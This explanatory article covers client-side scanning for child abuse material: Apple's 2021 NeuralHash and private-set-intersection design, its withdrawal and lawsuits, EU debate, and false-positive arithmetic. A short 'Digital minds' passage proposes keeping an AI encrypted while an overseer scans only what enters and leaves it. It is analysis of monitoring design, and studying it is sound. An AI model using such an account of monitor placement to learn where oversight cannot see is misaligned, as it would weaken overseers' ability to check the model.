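# Client-side scanning as a model for checking content before encryption

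## What is client-side scanning?

Client-side scanning is the automatic checking of content on a person's own device, before the device encrypts it or after it decrypts it. The "client" is the user's phone or computer, or an app on it, and the "server" is the company's machine that passes messages between clients. Most proposals target child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Governments and child-protection groups took up the idea because many messaging services now use end-to-end encryption (E2EE), which stops the company carrying a message from reading it and therefore from checking it. Apple designed a client-side scanner in 2021 and then dropped it. The EU has argued since 2022 over a proposed law nicknamed Chat Control. Its first draft covered encrypted messages, but negotiators have provisionally removed them, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat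 Control* (2026). UK law includes a power that might require scanning.

### One photo, from phone to phone

Suppose someone photographs her dog and sends the picture to a friend. The photo on her screen is plaintext, meaning content in readable form, whether text, sound or image. When she presses send, her phone encrypts the photo, using a key (a long secret number) to scramble the file into ciphertext, which nobody can turn back into a picture without the right key. The ciphertext goes to the messaging company's server and then to the friend's phone, which decrypts it and displays the photo.

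Who holds the encryption keys determines what the company can see as the photo travels. In a traditional messaging system, the platform keeps them on its own server, as Rahalkar and Virgaonkar explain in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge," 2022), a survey of moderation methods. Encryption then protects the photo from eavesdroppers on the network, but the company can decrypt and scan it on the server.

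*Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a critical study by fourteen security researchers, describes how server-side scanning usually works. The company picks a matching method and gives it to a curator, an organisation legally permitted to hold abuse images. In the United States this is the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), and in Britain the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF). The curator applies the method to its collection and returns a list of fingerprints, one for each image. The server compares every upload with the list, human reviewers may look at the matches, and the company may report confirmed ones to the authorities. Scanning on the server lets the company keep its method secret, use as much computing power as it likes and compare material across many accounts.

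With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient hold the keys. *SoK* (Scheffler and Mayer, 2023), a second survey, gives a formal definition with three parts. Confidentiality means that neither the company running the channel nor an attacker on the network can tell the encrypted message from random data, even if they can have messages of their choice encrypted for comparison. Integrity means that the receiver can tell if anyone altered the message on the way, and authentication means that the two ends can confirm each other's identity. The definition also covers online storage, where the sender and receiver are the same person. A server that holds only random-looking data has nothing to compare with a list, so this kind of check stops working.

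According to IWF's *Preventing the upload of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in E2EE environments* (2025), reports fell by around 40% in a year, or 6.9 million, after Meta brought end-to-end encryption to Messenger in December 2023. But reports are a rough measure of abuse. In *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022), Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, then technical directors at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its signals intelligence agency GCHQ, attribute many of the 29.4 million reports that NCMEC received in 2021 to people sharing an image in disgust or as a misplaced joke. A 40% fall in reports therefore does not necessarily mean that police lost 40% of the cases they could have pursued.

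When someone sends a friend a dog photo with end-to-end encryption, the photo is readable on the sender's phone before encryption and on the friend's phone after decryption. The encryption boundary is the point where readable content becomes encrypted, or encrypted content becomes readable. A client-side scanner checks content on the readable side of this boundary.

The procedure is otherwise close to the one on the server. The curator still supplies the list, but the company now sends it to every phone in ordinary software updates, and the phone does the comparing. If the phone finds a match, it may send the item to the server for a second automated check and perhaps to a human reviewer, and a report to the police may follow. Some designs keep the list on the server instead, and the phone sends a disguised query that returns only "match" or "no match". If phones sent the undisguised fingerprint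 of every photo, the company could take the fingerprint of a political cartoon and find out who was sharing it. Scheffler and Mayer do not count such a scheme as compatible with end-to-end encryption.

Abelson and colleagues point out that a scanner on a phone could check messages and also notes that the owner wrote for herself and never meant to send. In their analysis, a system intended as a private space counts as a client regardless of who owns the hardware, even if it runs on a machine elsewhere. A public blog counts as a server, even if its author hosts it at home.

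### What a scanner looks for

Known material is content that a curator has already confirmed and listed in a database. Scanners find it using perceptual hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from images. A perceptual hash stays the same, or nearly so, when someone resizes the image or saves it in another format, and some versions also survive cropping and rotation. Microsoft's PhotoDNA is a long-established example. A cryptographic hash would find only exact copies, because it changes completely if a single pixel changes. Because the list contains only fingerprints, a company can search for abuse images without possessing any, and so avoid what would itself be an offence in many countries.

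Checking content against a list can only detect copies of what is on the list. *Outside Looking In* (Kamara, Knodel and colleagues, 2021), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, cites a 2019 finding that 84% of reported CSAM images had been reported only once. For those images, there would have been no second reported copy for a list built from the reports to detect.

Detecting new material that is not yet in any database requires a classifier, a model that predicts whether content belongs to a category. Developers train it on examples of both prohibited and innocent images until it can sort images outside the training set. A phone camera's face detector works on the same principle, finding the faces of people who were not in its training pictures. Classifiers are also the usual tool for video and most text.

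Grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online intending sexual abuse, is even harder to detect because each message may be harmless on its own. Simple methods such as word lists work poorly. Abelson and colleagues describe a list of some 5,000 words, many of them slang for drugs and guns, that the European police agency Europol used for keyword searches. They expect that on ordinary phones the list would flag hunters, gun collectors and novelists. Levy and Robinson instead propose a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, that would run entirely on the phone and track the conversation as it develops. If the conversation seemed to be turning dangerous, the app would warn the likely victim and encourage her to report it.

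All of these tools make mistakes. A false positive is an innocent item that the scanner flags, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent items that it flags. A false negative is a prohibited item that the scanner misses.

### Reporting, warning and blocking

Scanners differ in what they do after finding a match, which matters at least as much as how they find it. Some report the match to an outside party, such as the company, a child-protection body or the police. Others keep the result on the device and either warn the user or refuse to send the item. Most objections to client-side scanning concern scanners that report matches.

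Scheffler and Mayer distinguish between full and partial client privacy. A scheme has full client privacy if it keeps every guarantee of the encrypted channel and gives no new information to the company or anyone else. A spam filter that runs on the phone and tells only its owner can meet this standard. A scheme that reports messages to someone else can offer at most partial client privacy. Messages the scanner doesn't flag stay confidential, but a designated third party may read the ones it does. Privacy then depends on which messages the scanner flags. Because of false positives and false negatives, these will never exactly match the messages its designers meant to flag. If someone expands the flagged set to include every message, the channel is no longer encrypted in any useful sense.

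In the research that Scheffler and Mayer surveyed, tools against spam and malicious software, which protect the user, nearly always had full client privacy. Of eight child-safety proposals, two offered full privacy, two offered partial privacy and four could offer either. The IWF's own model, which it calls upload prevention, is a blocking tool. The phone compares a file's fingerprint with the list, then blocks the file if it matches and sends it as usual if it doesn't. The IWF's account doesn't mention a report to anyone. Levy and Robinson's grooming detector lets the potential victim decide whether to report. This also has a practical advantage, because an offender has a reason to install a doctored app with the detector switched off, while a potential victim has little reason to do so.

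Keeping the result on the phone removes the most direct breach of privacy, but other objections remain. Scheffler and Mayer note that a small change to the code would turn a scanner that warns into one that reports. Kamara and colleagues accept that showing the result only to the user may preserve the privacy guarantee, but still reject hash matching on the phone because a hostile party might tamper with the list or study it to learn how to evade detection. Abelson and colleagues say that their criticisms hold whoever receives the alert. These are objections to having a scanner on the phone at all, and they are weaker against one that merely blocks content only because someone would have to alter it first.

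### Is the encryption still intact?

Client-side scanning followed a long campaign for keys that would let the police read encrypted communications. Landau (2021), in *Bugs in Our Pockets*, an article introducing the study she wrote with Abelson and others, traces the American campaign from the 1990s, when the government backed the Clipper design. Two agencies would each have held part of the key to a citizen's encrypted calls. A key would let the police open the messages they were authorised to read, whereas a scanner examines everyone's messages and is meant to disclose only those that match.

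Supporters say that this leaves the encryption untouched. The phone encrypts the dog photo as before, the company never receives a key, and nobody decrypts anything on the way. In Landau's summary of their case, people with no abuse material on their phones have nothing to fear, because no information about them leaves the device. The IWF adds that checks before encryption are already routine: messaging apps compare files with lists of known malicious software, and WhatsApp fetches a preview of a web link on the sender's phone before it encrypts the message. Levy and Robinson, writing in their own names and not setting out government policy, found no reason why client-side scanning could not be done safely in many situations.

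Critics respond that users were promised more than strong encryption. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, the promise is that only users and the people they write to can read their messages or analyse them to work out what they are about. In its view, a scanner breaks that promise even though the encryption is as strong as ever. Abelson and colleagues also reject the comparison with antivirus software, because antivirus software protects the device's owner, while a scanner of this kind looks for evidence against her.

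Supporters and critics of client-side scanning disagree partly over what end-to-end encryption means. Kamara and colleagues call a service end-to-end encrypted if only the sender and authorised recipients know the keys, and they infer that nobody in between can learn anything about the content. That inference held for decades, but it fails when a phone scans messages and reports a match, because the report reveals something about a message without revealing a key. Supporters are right that the sender and recipients remain the only ones with the keys. But people use encrypted messengers to keep content private, and the keys matter to them only as a means to that. The critics therefore have the stronger argument against scanners that report matches, though their case against scanners that only warn or block depends on what those scanners might become.

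### Digital minds

The same compromise might also be applied to digital minds, minds that run as software, whether AIs or emulated brains (working copies of brains inside computers). If a digital mind has interests of its own, privacy may be among them. It would run on a machine owned or operated by a host, and a host that could read the mind's plaintext could read its thoughts. The mind might therefore run encrypted, but that would also shut out any overseer, the person or body charged with checking what the mind sends and receives, who might want to know whether it was helping someone commit a crime or being mistreated. One proposal, modelled on client-side scanning, is to keep the mind encrypted and scan only what enters and leaves it, with the scanner placed at the encryption boundary around the mind. Unlike the woman with the dog photo, who owns the phone her scanner runs on, a digital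 mind would be running on its host's machine.

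## How did Apple's 2021 system work, and why was it dropped?

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos being uploaded to iCloud Photos, its online photo storage, for known CSAM. Companies that scan for abuse material usually keep their methods secret. The security researcher Adam Caudill (2021) noted that month that Dropbox, for example, refuses to reveal anything meaningful about how it scans its customers' files. Apple, however, published a description of the cryptography, a review of possible attacks and the opinions of outside academics, so anyone can follow a photo through the design step by step, although Apple never switched the system on.

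The system was designed to check only photos that a phone uploaded to iCloud. If the owner turned iCloud Photos off, the phone would compute no fingerprints, according to Apple's *Security Threat Model Review* (2021). Apple held the keys to the photos in iCloud at the time, so it could have scanned them on its own servers. It chose to start the comparison on the phone because it wanted to learn nothing about photos that were not on the list. The system could also have kept working if Apple later adopted end-to-end encryption. The Educated Guesswork blog post *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* points out that Apple's reviewers would have worked from small copies sent along with the photos, so they would not have needed the originals.

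### Turning a photo into a fingerprint

Suppose the woman with the dog photo stores it in iCloud. Her phone first computes the photo's NeuralHash, Apple's own perceptual hash. A neural network, a program trained on many images, turns the picture into a long list of numbers describing how it looks, and the phone shortens that list to a string of ones and zeros. Each measurement contributes one bit, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *How Apple intends checking images for CSAM* (2021). In effect, the bit records which side of a dividing line the picture falls on. A cropped, resized or black-and-white copy gives slightly different numbers, but they usually fall on the same sides, so the string stays the same.

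Apple designed NeuralHash only to tell whether two files show the same image, not to classify what an image shows. Two different photos can still share a NeuralHash, either by accident or because someone has altered one to match the other. Programmers managed to make such alterations within weeks of the announcement.

### Comparing it with a list the phone cannot read

The list held only fingerprints supplied by both NCMEC and at least one child-safety organisation under a different government. Apple did not want phone owners to read the list, because an offender could then work out which images were safe to keep. For the same reason, the result of checking a photo had to be unreadable on the phone. Apple was not supposed to learn anything about photos that did not match.

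Private set intersection (PSI) is a protocol that lets two parties find the items they have in common without showing each other the rest. In Apple's version, only the server gets the result. With every photo, the phone uploads a safety voucher, a small encrypted file containing the photo's NeuralHash and a "visual derivative", such as a low-resolution copy. The phone encrypts the voucher so that Apple can open it only if that hash is on the list. *The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) explains how this works, and small whole numbers are enough to illustrate the idea.

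Apple picks a secret number, say 7, and a public number, say 2, and publishes their product, 14. Suppose one listed image has the fingerprint 5. Apple multiplies 5 by its secret number and puts the result, 35, in a table that it sends to every phone. The fingerprint determines the entry's slot in the table, so a phone can use a photo's fingerprint to find the slot to check.

Now a phone uploads a photo whose fingerprint is also 5. It looks in the slot and finds 35. It then picks two random numbers, say 3 and 4, and uses them twice, once with the fingerprint and the public number, and once with the table entry and the published product:

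3 × 5 + 4 × 2 = 23

3 × 35 + 4 × 14 = 161

The phone turns 161 into a key, encrypts the voucher with it, and sends Apple the voucher and the number 23. Apple multiplies 23 by its secret number, 7, to get 161, derives the same key, and decrypts the voucher.

The dog photo has the fingerprint 6, and its slot holds 35. The phone again locks the voucher with 161, but the number it sends is 3 × 6 + 4 × 2 = 26. Apple multiplies 26 by 7 and gets 182, which is the wrong key, so the voucher stays locked. In general, if Apple's secret is a, the fingerprint is H, the public number is G and the phone's random numbers are b and c, Apple computes a(bH + cG), which equals b(aH) + c(aG). The phone locked the voucher with that same value only if the slot held aH, which means that H was on the list.

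With ordinary numbers, the phone could calculate the secret by dividing 14 by 2. Apple's protocol instead uses points on an elliptic curve, where multiplying a point by a number is quick but nobody knows a practical way to reverse the multiplication. The phone therefore cannot distinguish a real entry from the random points Apple puts in the empty slots. The random numbers b and c protect the phone's owner by disguising the fingerprint in the value her phone sends.

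In the real protocol, a fingerprint can sit in either of two slots, so the phone checks both and sends two locks. A match opens exactly one of them. Some fingerprints fit in neither slot, and Apple leaves them out of the list. Bhowmick and colleagues expect this to matter little, because Apple would update the list periodically and each update would leave out a different random few.

### Keeping the vouchers sealed until about 30 match

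One match does not let Apple see the picture. PSI removes only the outer layer of encryption, and the visual derivative is still encrypted with a second key, which the phone generated and never sends whole. The same key encrypts the inner layer of every voucher from an account, and each voucher carries one share of it. This is threshold secret sharing, which splits a key into shares so that a set number of them can rebuild it and fewer reveal nothing.

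The simplest case is a threshold of two. Suppose the key is the number 5. The phone chooses a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at height 5, such as y = 5 + 3x, and puts a different point from the line in each voucher, for example (1, 8), (2, 11) and (4, 17). Anyone who has two of these points can draw the line and read off the 5. Someone who has only (1, 8) can draw a line from it to any height on the axis, so the point doesn't rule out any key.

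A threshold of three needs a parabola, because it takes three points to fix one. For a threshold of 30 the phone uses a polynomial of degree 29,

y = k + c₁x + c₂x² + … + c₂₉x²⁹,

where k is the key and the phone picks the other 29 coefficients at random. The formula has 30 unknowns, and 30 points determine them all. With 29 points, every value of k is still possible. An attacker with unlimited computing power would do no better, as the cryptographer Benny Pinkas (2021), in *A Review of the Cryptography Behind the Apple PSI System*, notes, whereas the PSI lock depends on problems that are merely too hard for today's computers.

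When an account reaches the threshold, Apple rebuilds the key and opens the inner layer of the matching vouchers. The voucher for the dog photo stays closed even then, because Apple couldn't open its outer layer.

### Hiding the running count

Apple cannot see a matching picture before the thirtieth match, but it could still count how many outer locks had opened, and even a count of 12 could damage someone. To hide the real count, the phone replaces some real vouchers with synthetic ones. Apple can open the outer lock of a synthetic voucher, but the voucher contains only noise and a useless share.

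Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) gives an example in which Apple can open 95 vouchers from one account, of which 25 are real matches and 70 are synthetic. Apple has too few good shares to rebuild the key, and it can't tell how many matches are real or which ones they are. Once there are enough real matches, Apple has to separate them from the synthetic ones. Each real voucher therefore carries extra values that all lie on the same set of curves, while the corresponding values in a synthetic voucher are random. An algorithm by Don Coppersmith and Madhu Sudan can pick out the values that belong together, as long as the number of synthetic vouchers stays below a fixed limit.

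Apple would learn a little about a user's photos before the account crossed the threshold, although it states that its servers "learn nothing" until then. Bhowmick and colleagues describe a server that marks a voucher as non-matching as soon as it fails to open, so Apple would know that most photos were not on the list. If only four vouchers from an account opened, Apple would also know that the account had at most four matches. How much the synthetic vouchers conceal depends on how often phones send them, and Apple said only that it would keep their total proportional to the threshold.

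### After the thirtieth match

Apple's servers next compare the visual derivatives with the list again, using a second, independent perceptual hash. This step is meant to catch innocent pictures that someone has doctored to match under NeuralHash. Educated Guesswork points out that the second hash must also be secret, since otherwise an attacker could doctor a picture to match under both. It is easier to keep secret than NeuralHash because it runs only on servers, and Apple could replace it without changing anyone's phone.

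If the second hash confirms the matches, a human reviewer at Apple looks at the visual derivatives. The reviewer has no copies of the listed images to compare them with and decides only whether the pictures show child sexual abuse. If they do, Apple disables the account and reports it to NCMEC, which works with the police. The owner can appeal to get the account back. If the pictures are innocent, the reviewer files no report and passes the case to Apple's engineers.

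Apple's stated aim was to find collections of known material, and the threshold limited what the system could catch. Apple would never have been alerted to someone with 20 listed images in iCloud, or to someone with thousands of images that were not yet in any database.

### Is one in a trillion right?

Apple promised that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be less than one in a trillion. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021), published with the announcement, gives this as a yearly rate, while the later *Security Threat Model Review* mentions no period. At that yearly rate, a service with a billion accounts would wrongly flag one about once in a thousand years.

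To calculate the figure, Apple first compared 100 million photos containing no abuse material with NCMEC's list and found three false matches. It found none in a separate set of about 500,000 pornographic images. Apple then assumed a much higher error rate, one in a million. It described the margin as two orders of magnitude, although the assumed rate is only about 33 times the rate observed in the first test. Three false matches are too few to measure the rate precisely, but even the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, about nine in 100 million, is less than a tenth of the rate Apple assumed.

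Take a library of 100,000 photos. At one error per million photos, it will contain 0.1 false matches on average. When a large number of items each have the same small, independent chance of an error, the number of errors closely follows the Poisson distribution. If the average is m, the chance of exactly n errors is

e⁻ᵐ × mⁿ / n!

where e is about 2.718 and n! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n. For an average of 0.1 and 30 errors, this gives

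0.905 × 10⁻³⁰ / (2.65 × 10³²) ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁶³.

Adding the chances of 31 or more errors makes almost no difference. For this library, the risk is lower than the one in a trillion (10⁻¹²) Apple promised by a factor of more than 10⁵⁰. A threshold of eight would have been enough to meet that promise for this library.

Apple set the threshold at 30 matches by assuming that every photo library is larger than the largest one in iCloud. Educated Guesswork notes that anyone could work backwards from the threshold to the size of that largest library, but doesn't do the calculation. The calculation gives about 5.8 million photos, which is the largest library for which a threshold of 30 keeps the risk of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion, assuming one false match per million photos.

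Apple's claim therefore holds up by a wide margin, as long as the assumptions behind the arithmetic are right. One is that errors are independent. But people often take many nearly identical pictures in a row, and a perceptual hash is designed to give such pictures the same fingerprint. In the published protocol each photo has its own identifier and its own share of the key, so 30 near-copies of one falsely matching photo would count as 30 matches. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a library of 100,000 photos consisted entirely of bursts of 30 near-copies. It would contain about 3,300 different scenes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, and the chance that at least one scene pushed the account over the threshold would be about one in 300. Real libraries are nothing like this, but the example shows how much of that factor of 10⁵⁰ comes from assuming that errors are independent.

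The calculation also assumes that everyone's photos resemble the test photos. Open Privacy, a Canadian non-profit that builds privacy tools, objected that the public knew nothing about the pictures Apple had tested, and that a general method for comparing images might not work equally well on all kinds of image. The threshold gives a good deal of protection against this problem. If one person's photos produced false matches a hundred times as often as Apple assumed, a library of 100,000 would contain ten on average, and the chance of 30 or more would be about one in four million, which is still small but far higher than one in a trillion. If they produced false matches a thousand times as often, the average would be 100, and the system would almost certainly flag the account.

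This arithmetic doesn't apply if somebody is trying to cause matches. Educated Guesswork calls Apple's procedure fairly reasonable when there is no attacker and useless when there is one. An attacker who knew the NeuralHash of a listed image, from a leak or by computing it from the image, could alter innocent pictures until they had the same hash, then try to get 30 of them into a victim's iCloud library. The victim would be protected by the secret second hash and by the human reviewer, who would see that the pictures were harmless. If the pictures got past the second hash, the victim would avoid a police report, but the reviewer would still have looked at small copies of pictures from her library.

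### What the outside experts vouched for

Apple published assessments by three academics, all written in July 2021. Pinkas, who pioneered research on private set intersection, confirmed the security proofs. Mihir Bellare, a cryptographer at the University of California, San Diego, contributed a second proof by different methods. *The Apple PSI Protocol* (Bellare, 2021) explains that this proof quantifies the security at the key sizes Apple would use. David Forsyth, a computer vision researcher, assessed the accuracy of the matching in *Apple's CSAM detection technology* (2021), relying on experimental results that Apple had shown him.

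The two cryptographers established that Apple cannot open the voucher of a photo whose fingerprint is not in the table, and that the phone's owner cannot read the table. Pinkas also writes that the chance of wrongly matching a fingerprint is about as small as that of guessing an encryption key. This could mislead a casual reader, because it covers only the comparison of fingerprints. If two different photos have the same NeuralHash, the protocol correctly reports that their fingerprints match, but the result is still a false positive for the owner of the innocent photo, and Apple's own test had found three of these.

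Forsyth addressed errors of this kind and judged that harmless users were very unlikely to lose any privacy. He described the false negative rate, the share of listed pictures that the system misses, as "moderate". He thought this mattered little because the system would almost certainly detect anyone who tried to store many listed pictures.

All three supported the project in general terms. Pinkas praised its balance between privacy and usefulness, and Bellare called action against CSAM a laudable step. In their assessments, none of them examined whether the list held only abuse images, or what Apple would do if a government ordered it to search for something else. Canetti, Ha and Kaptchuk (2026), in *Analyzing Cryptography in Context*, attribute this sort of omission to the habits of the field, in which cryptographers do not expect whoever analyses a protocol to write down the social properties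 the finished system should have. The paper proposes a framework for doing so and applies it to Apple's design.

### The withdrawal

Most of the opposition concerned what the proofs left out. Within about a week of the announcement, security researchers and the EFF were warning that governments could use the system for mass surveillance (MacRumors, *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document*, 2021). Apple responded in its *Security Threat Model Review*, promising to refuse any request to add other kinds of image to the list and pointing out that the scanner worked only on uploads to iCloud.

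Educated Guesswork argued that the restriction to iCloud offered little reassurance. The reviewers needed only the visual derivative, so Apple could extend the scanner to every photo on the phone without much trouble. It could also scan pictures in other companies' apps, many of which probably use Apple's software to display images. Apple would have to redesign parts of the system, but Educated Guesswork said it had "already done the hard part".

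The criticism hardest to dismiss came from two researchers who had built a similar system. Jonathan Mayer, co-author of the survey that distinguishes full from partial client privacy, and his Princeton colleague Anunay Kulshrestha had spent two years on a project to identify CSAM in end-to-end encrypted services. They called the technology dangerous in a *Washington Post* article, according to MacRumors' *University Researchers Who Built a CSAM Scanning System Urge Apple* (2021).

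Apple postponed the launch in early September 2021, a month after announcing it. Techdirt's *Client-Side Scanning Is An Insecure Nightmare Just Waiting To Be Exploited* attributes the pause to the experts' objections. In December 2022 Apple abandoned the plan and introduced optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud backups and photos. For customers who turn this on, Apple has also given up server-side scanning, because it no longer holds their keys.

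Apple explained its decision more fully in August 2023, in a letter to the Heat Initiative, an American child-safety group that was preparing a campaign against the decision. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, wrote that scanning everyone's stored photos would create new openings for data thieves. He also warned that a scanner for one kind of content would lead to bulk surveillance and to demands to search encrypted messages for other kinds. Apple has since said in court filings that it dropped NeuralHash to avoid risks to users' security and privacy, according to *美国法院裁定苹果无需为iCloud用户上传内容担责*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026).

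The warning about data thieves applies more to a server full of readable photos than to the 2021 design, in which a thief who stole the vouchers could not have opened the ones that did not match. The slippery slope is the more serious reason. Apple had tried to answer that objection in 2021 by promising to refuse such demands, but by 2023, with the cryptography unchanged, it had apparently come to doubt that its promise would be enough.

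Sarah Gardner, who leads the Heat Initiative, had written to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, that the 2021 design respected privacy and would have removed millions of abuse images and videos from iCloud. Her group wanted Apple to detect, report and remove known abuse material, and to give users better ways to report it. She answers the point about data thieves well, but does less to address the fear of a slippery slope, because a government might later make Apple search for other things even if the scanner does its original job well.

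### The lawsuits

In 2024, two women using the names Amy and Jessica sued Apple in a federal court in San Jose, California. Images of their childhood abuse had circulated for years. They argued that Apple knew about the abuse material in iCloud and chose not to use technology that could find it, and cited NeuralHash as evidence. They hoped to represent about 2,680 victims and estimated the damages at $32.8 billion, 凤凰网 reports. They also asked the court to order changes to iCloud.

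Judge Noël Wise had already dismissed one version of the complaint and allowed the plaintiffs to amend it. In July 2026 she dismissed the case for good, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026). She relied on Section 230, the American law under which online platforms are not liable for what their users post. She also found that no existing law requires a company to search for CSAM, and said it was up to lawmakers to fix the problem. She wrote that the victims "deserve better", according to Law360's *Apple Again Beats Suit Over CSAM Detection Failures*. Their lawyers said after the ruling that they were considering an appeal.

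The judge's ruling means that American federal law, as she reads it, let Apple choose whether to drop the scanner. She did not decide whether Apple was right to drop it.

A second case is still open. West Virginia's attorney general sued Apple under consumer protection law in February 2026 (Sellers, 2026, *A West Virginia lawsuit against Apple will remain in West Virginia courts*). The state alleges that Apple's business practices and product design shield abuse material from detection. The case moved to a federal court, which sent it back to the state courts in July 2026 (Dickerson, 2026, *W.Va. CSAM suit against Apple remanded back to state court*). Judge Wise's ruling does not bind those courts. The state's emphasis on Apple's own design decisions may also help it avoid Section 230, which covers what users post, though Amy and Jessica made a similar argument and lost.

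### The scanner that Apple kept

On the same day in 2021, Apple announced another scanner, Communication Safety, and a version of it is now in use. It looks for nudity in pictures that a child sends or receives, using a classifier, so it needs no list. When it detects nudity, it blurs the picture and warns the child. In the original plan, Apple would also have sent a message to the parents of a child under 13 who went ahead despite two warnings, if the parents had asked for this. Apple later removed that message. Apple's current description, *Expanded Protections*, says that the phone analyses images and videos without sending any information off the device, and that nobody receives a notification. Since iOS 18, a child may need the family's Screen Time passcode to open or send such a picture.

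Communication Safety does not need a threshold, synthetic vouchers or human reviewers because it reports to nobody. When its classifier is sometimes wrong, the result is an unnecessary warning, for example on a picture of a beach. Apple itself wrote in 2021 that the risk from false positives is much smaller when no data leaves the phone silently. But this choice hurts people such as Amy and Jessica, because a warning may stop a child from sending a picture but does nothing about a collection that an adult already keeps in iCloud. *CSAM-Streit* (Nicolas, 2026) notes that Apple does not check iCloud files for abuse material.

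## How often does a scanner get it wrong?

Apple promised that its system would wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion, but it could do so only because the system ignored accounts with fewer than about 30 matches. Many scanners act on a single item. The share of their flags that are wrong depends on the scanner's accuracy and on the base rate, which is how common prohibited material is among everything people send. When the base rate is very low, even an accurate scanner may flag far more innocent items than prohibited ones.

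### The base-rate problem

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the users of a messaging service send 10 billion items a day and one in a million is illegal, or 10,000 items. Suppose also that the scanner catches 90% of illegal items and has a false positive rate of 0.1%, meaning it wrongly flags one innocent item in a thousand. Each day it would find 9,000 illegal items and miss 1,000. Because nearly all of the 10 billion items are innocent, it would also wrongly flag about 10 million, so fewer than one in a thousand flagged items would be illegal.

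Statisticians call the share of flags that are right the scanner's precision. If p is the base rate, r is the share of illegal items that the scanner catches and f is the false positive rate, then

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

In the example, f is 0.001, more than a thousand times larger than pr, which is 0.0000009. Catching every illegal item would barely increase the share of flags that are right, since r would rise only from 0.9 to 1. The false positive rate has to fall. At about one in 1.1 million, half of the flags would be right. At one in a billion, the scanner would flag only 10 innocent items a day alongside the 9,000 illegal ones, and 99.9% of its flags would be right.

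A base rate of one in a million is not far from what companies find. Microsoft checked 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified more than 26,000 as CSAM, or about one in 370,000, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), which reviews voluntary scanning in the EU. LinkedIn found three in roughly 49 million images and videos over two years. The true shares are probably higher, because these counts leave out whatever the scanners missed.

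A company can have people check the flags before it reports anyone. If a reviewer spent ten seconds on each of the 10 million false flags in the example, the work would take about 28,000 hours a day, or about 3,500 people working eight-hour shifts. Abelson and colleagues report that Facebook alone had 15,000 moderators, so a very large company could staff this. But strangers would look at 10 million wrongly flagged private items every day.

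### Why matching known images does better

Matching photos against a list with a perceptual hash is much easier than classifying them, because most innocent photos look nothing like any picture on the list. The most widely used tool of this kind, Microsoft's PhotoDNA, has run on companies' servers for more than 15 years. The European Commission puts its false positive rate at no more than one in 50 billion, citing 2019 testimony to the US Congress by Hany Farid, a computer scientist who helped develop PhotoDNA.

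At that rate, the service in the example would wrongly flag one item every five days. However, the Commission does not specify whether the figure applies to each photo or to each comparison between a photo and one entry on the list. If it applies to each comparison and the list has a million entries, the scanner would wrongly flag about one photo in 50,000, or 200,000 a day, and fewer than one flag in twenty would be correct.

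Other evidence suggests the real figure for hash matching lies between these extremes. Apple's test of NeuralHash gave a false positive rate of about one in 33 million. Google told the Commission that human reviewers failed to confirm 10 of the 1,834 items that its hash matching flagged in 2024. Google did not say how many items it had checked, but if it finds abuse material about as often as Microsoft does, its rate would be roughly one in 70 million. Some of the ten may have been mistakes in the list rather than in the matching.

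At Apple's measured rate, the service in the example would get about 300 false flags a day. If every illegal item were on the list, 97% of its flags would be right, but in practice many illegal items would not be listed. If the list covered only a fifth of the 10,000 illegal items, the scanner would find 1,800 and miss 8,200, and about 86% of its flags would still be right.

Defenders of scanning rely heavily on the record of hash matching. The IWF calls it effective and privacy-preserving, and the Commission concludes that reviewers overwhelmingly confirm what the tools flag. Europol processed 1.1 million of the resulting reports across 24 European countries in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*, but that figure does not show how many were correct. The defenders are right that hash matching rarely flags an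 innocent picture as a listed one when nobody is trying to cause a false match. But their evidence comes from scanning on servers, where a company can keep its method secret and correct mistakes centrally.

### What companies count as an error

Five companies gave the Commission data for 2023 and 2024. None reported errors separately for each technology, and they did not agree on what counted as an error.

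| Company | 2023 | 2024 | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% (18 of 1,576) | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | Flags from hash matching that human reviewers did not confirm |
| Meta | 0.32% (11,600 of 3.6 million) | 0.12% (1,800 of 1.5 million) | Items restored after an appeal, as a share of all items Meta acted on |
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Flags for new material or grooming on which moderators took no action |
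| LinkedIn | 0% (0 of 0) | 0% (0 of 0) | Account restrictions reversed, as a share of appeals |
| Microsoft | No figure | No figure | Microsoft said it had too little data |

Google and Yubo give the share of flags that were wrong. Their numbers are useful because they describe real traffic with its real base rate, but they don't measure how much prohibited material the scanners missed. None of the figures above is a false positive rate, which is the share of innocent items that a scanner wrongly flags.

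Meta's figure is harder to interpret because it includes only mistakes that users successfully appealed, leaving out those where the user gave up or never tried. Users appealed against Meta's action on about 254,500 items in 2023, and Meta restored 4.6% of those. If Meta had been wrong just as often about the items nobody appealed, the error rate would have been 4.6% instead of 0.32%. The true rate is probably lower than 4.6%, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal, but the data don't show how much lower.

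Human review does not catch everything either. Google restored 19 accounts in 2024 after 216 appeals, and its error figure does not include those accounts. The companies did not explain why they restored accounts, so some of the 19 cases may not have involved scanner errors.

Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament and a leading opponent of the EU's scanning laws, reads the same document as an admission of failure. In *Chat control evaluation report*, he objects to "significant error rates" and to the Commission's inability to connect scanning with convictions. He is right about convictions, since the Commission writes that the available data do not allow a clear link between reports and convictions. His objection to error rates fits Yubo's figures much better than it fits Google's hash matching.

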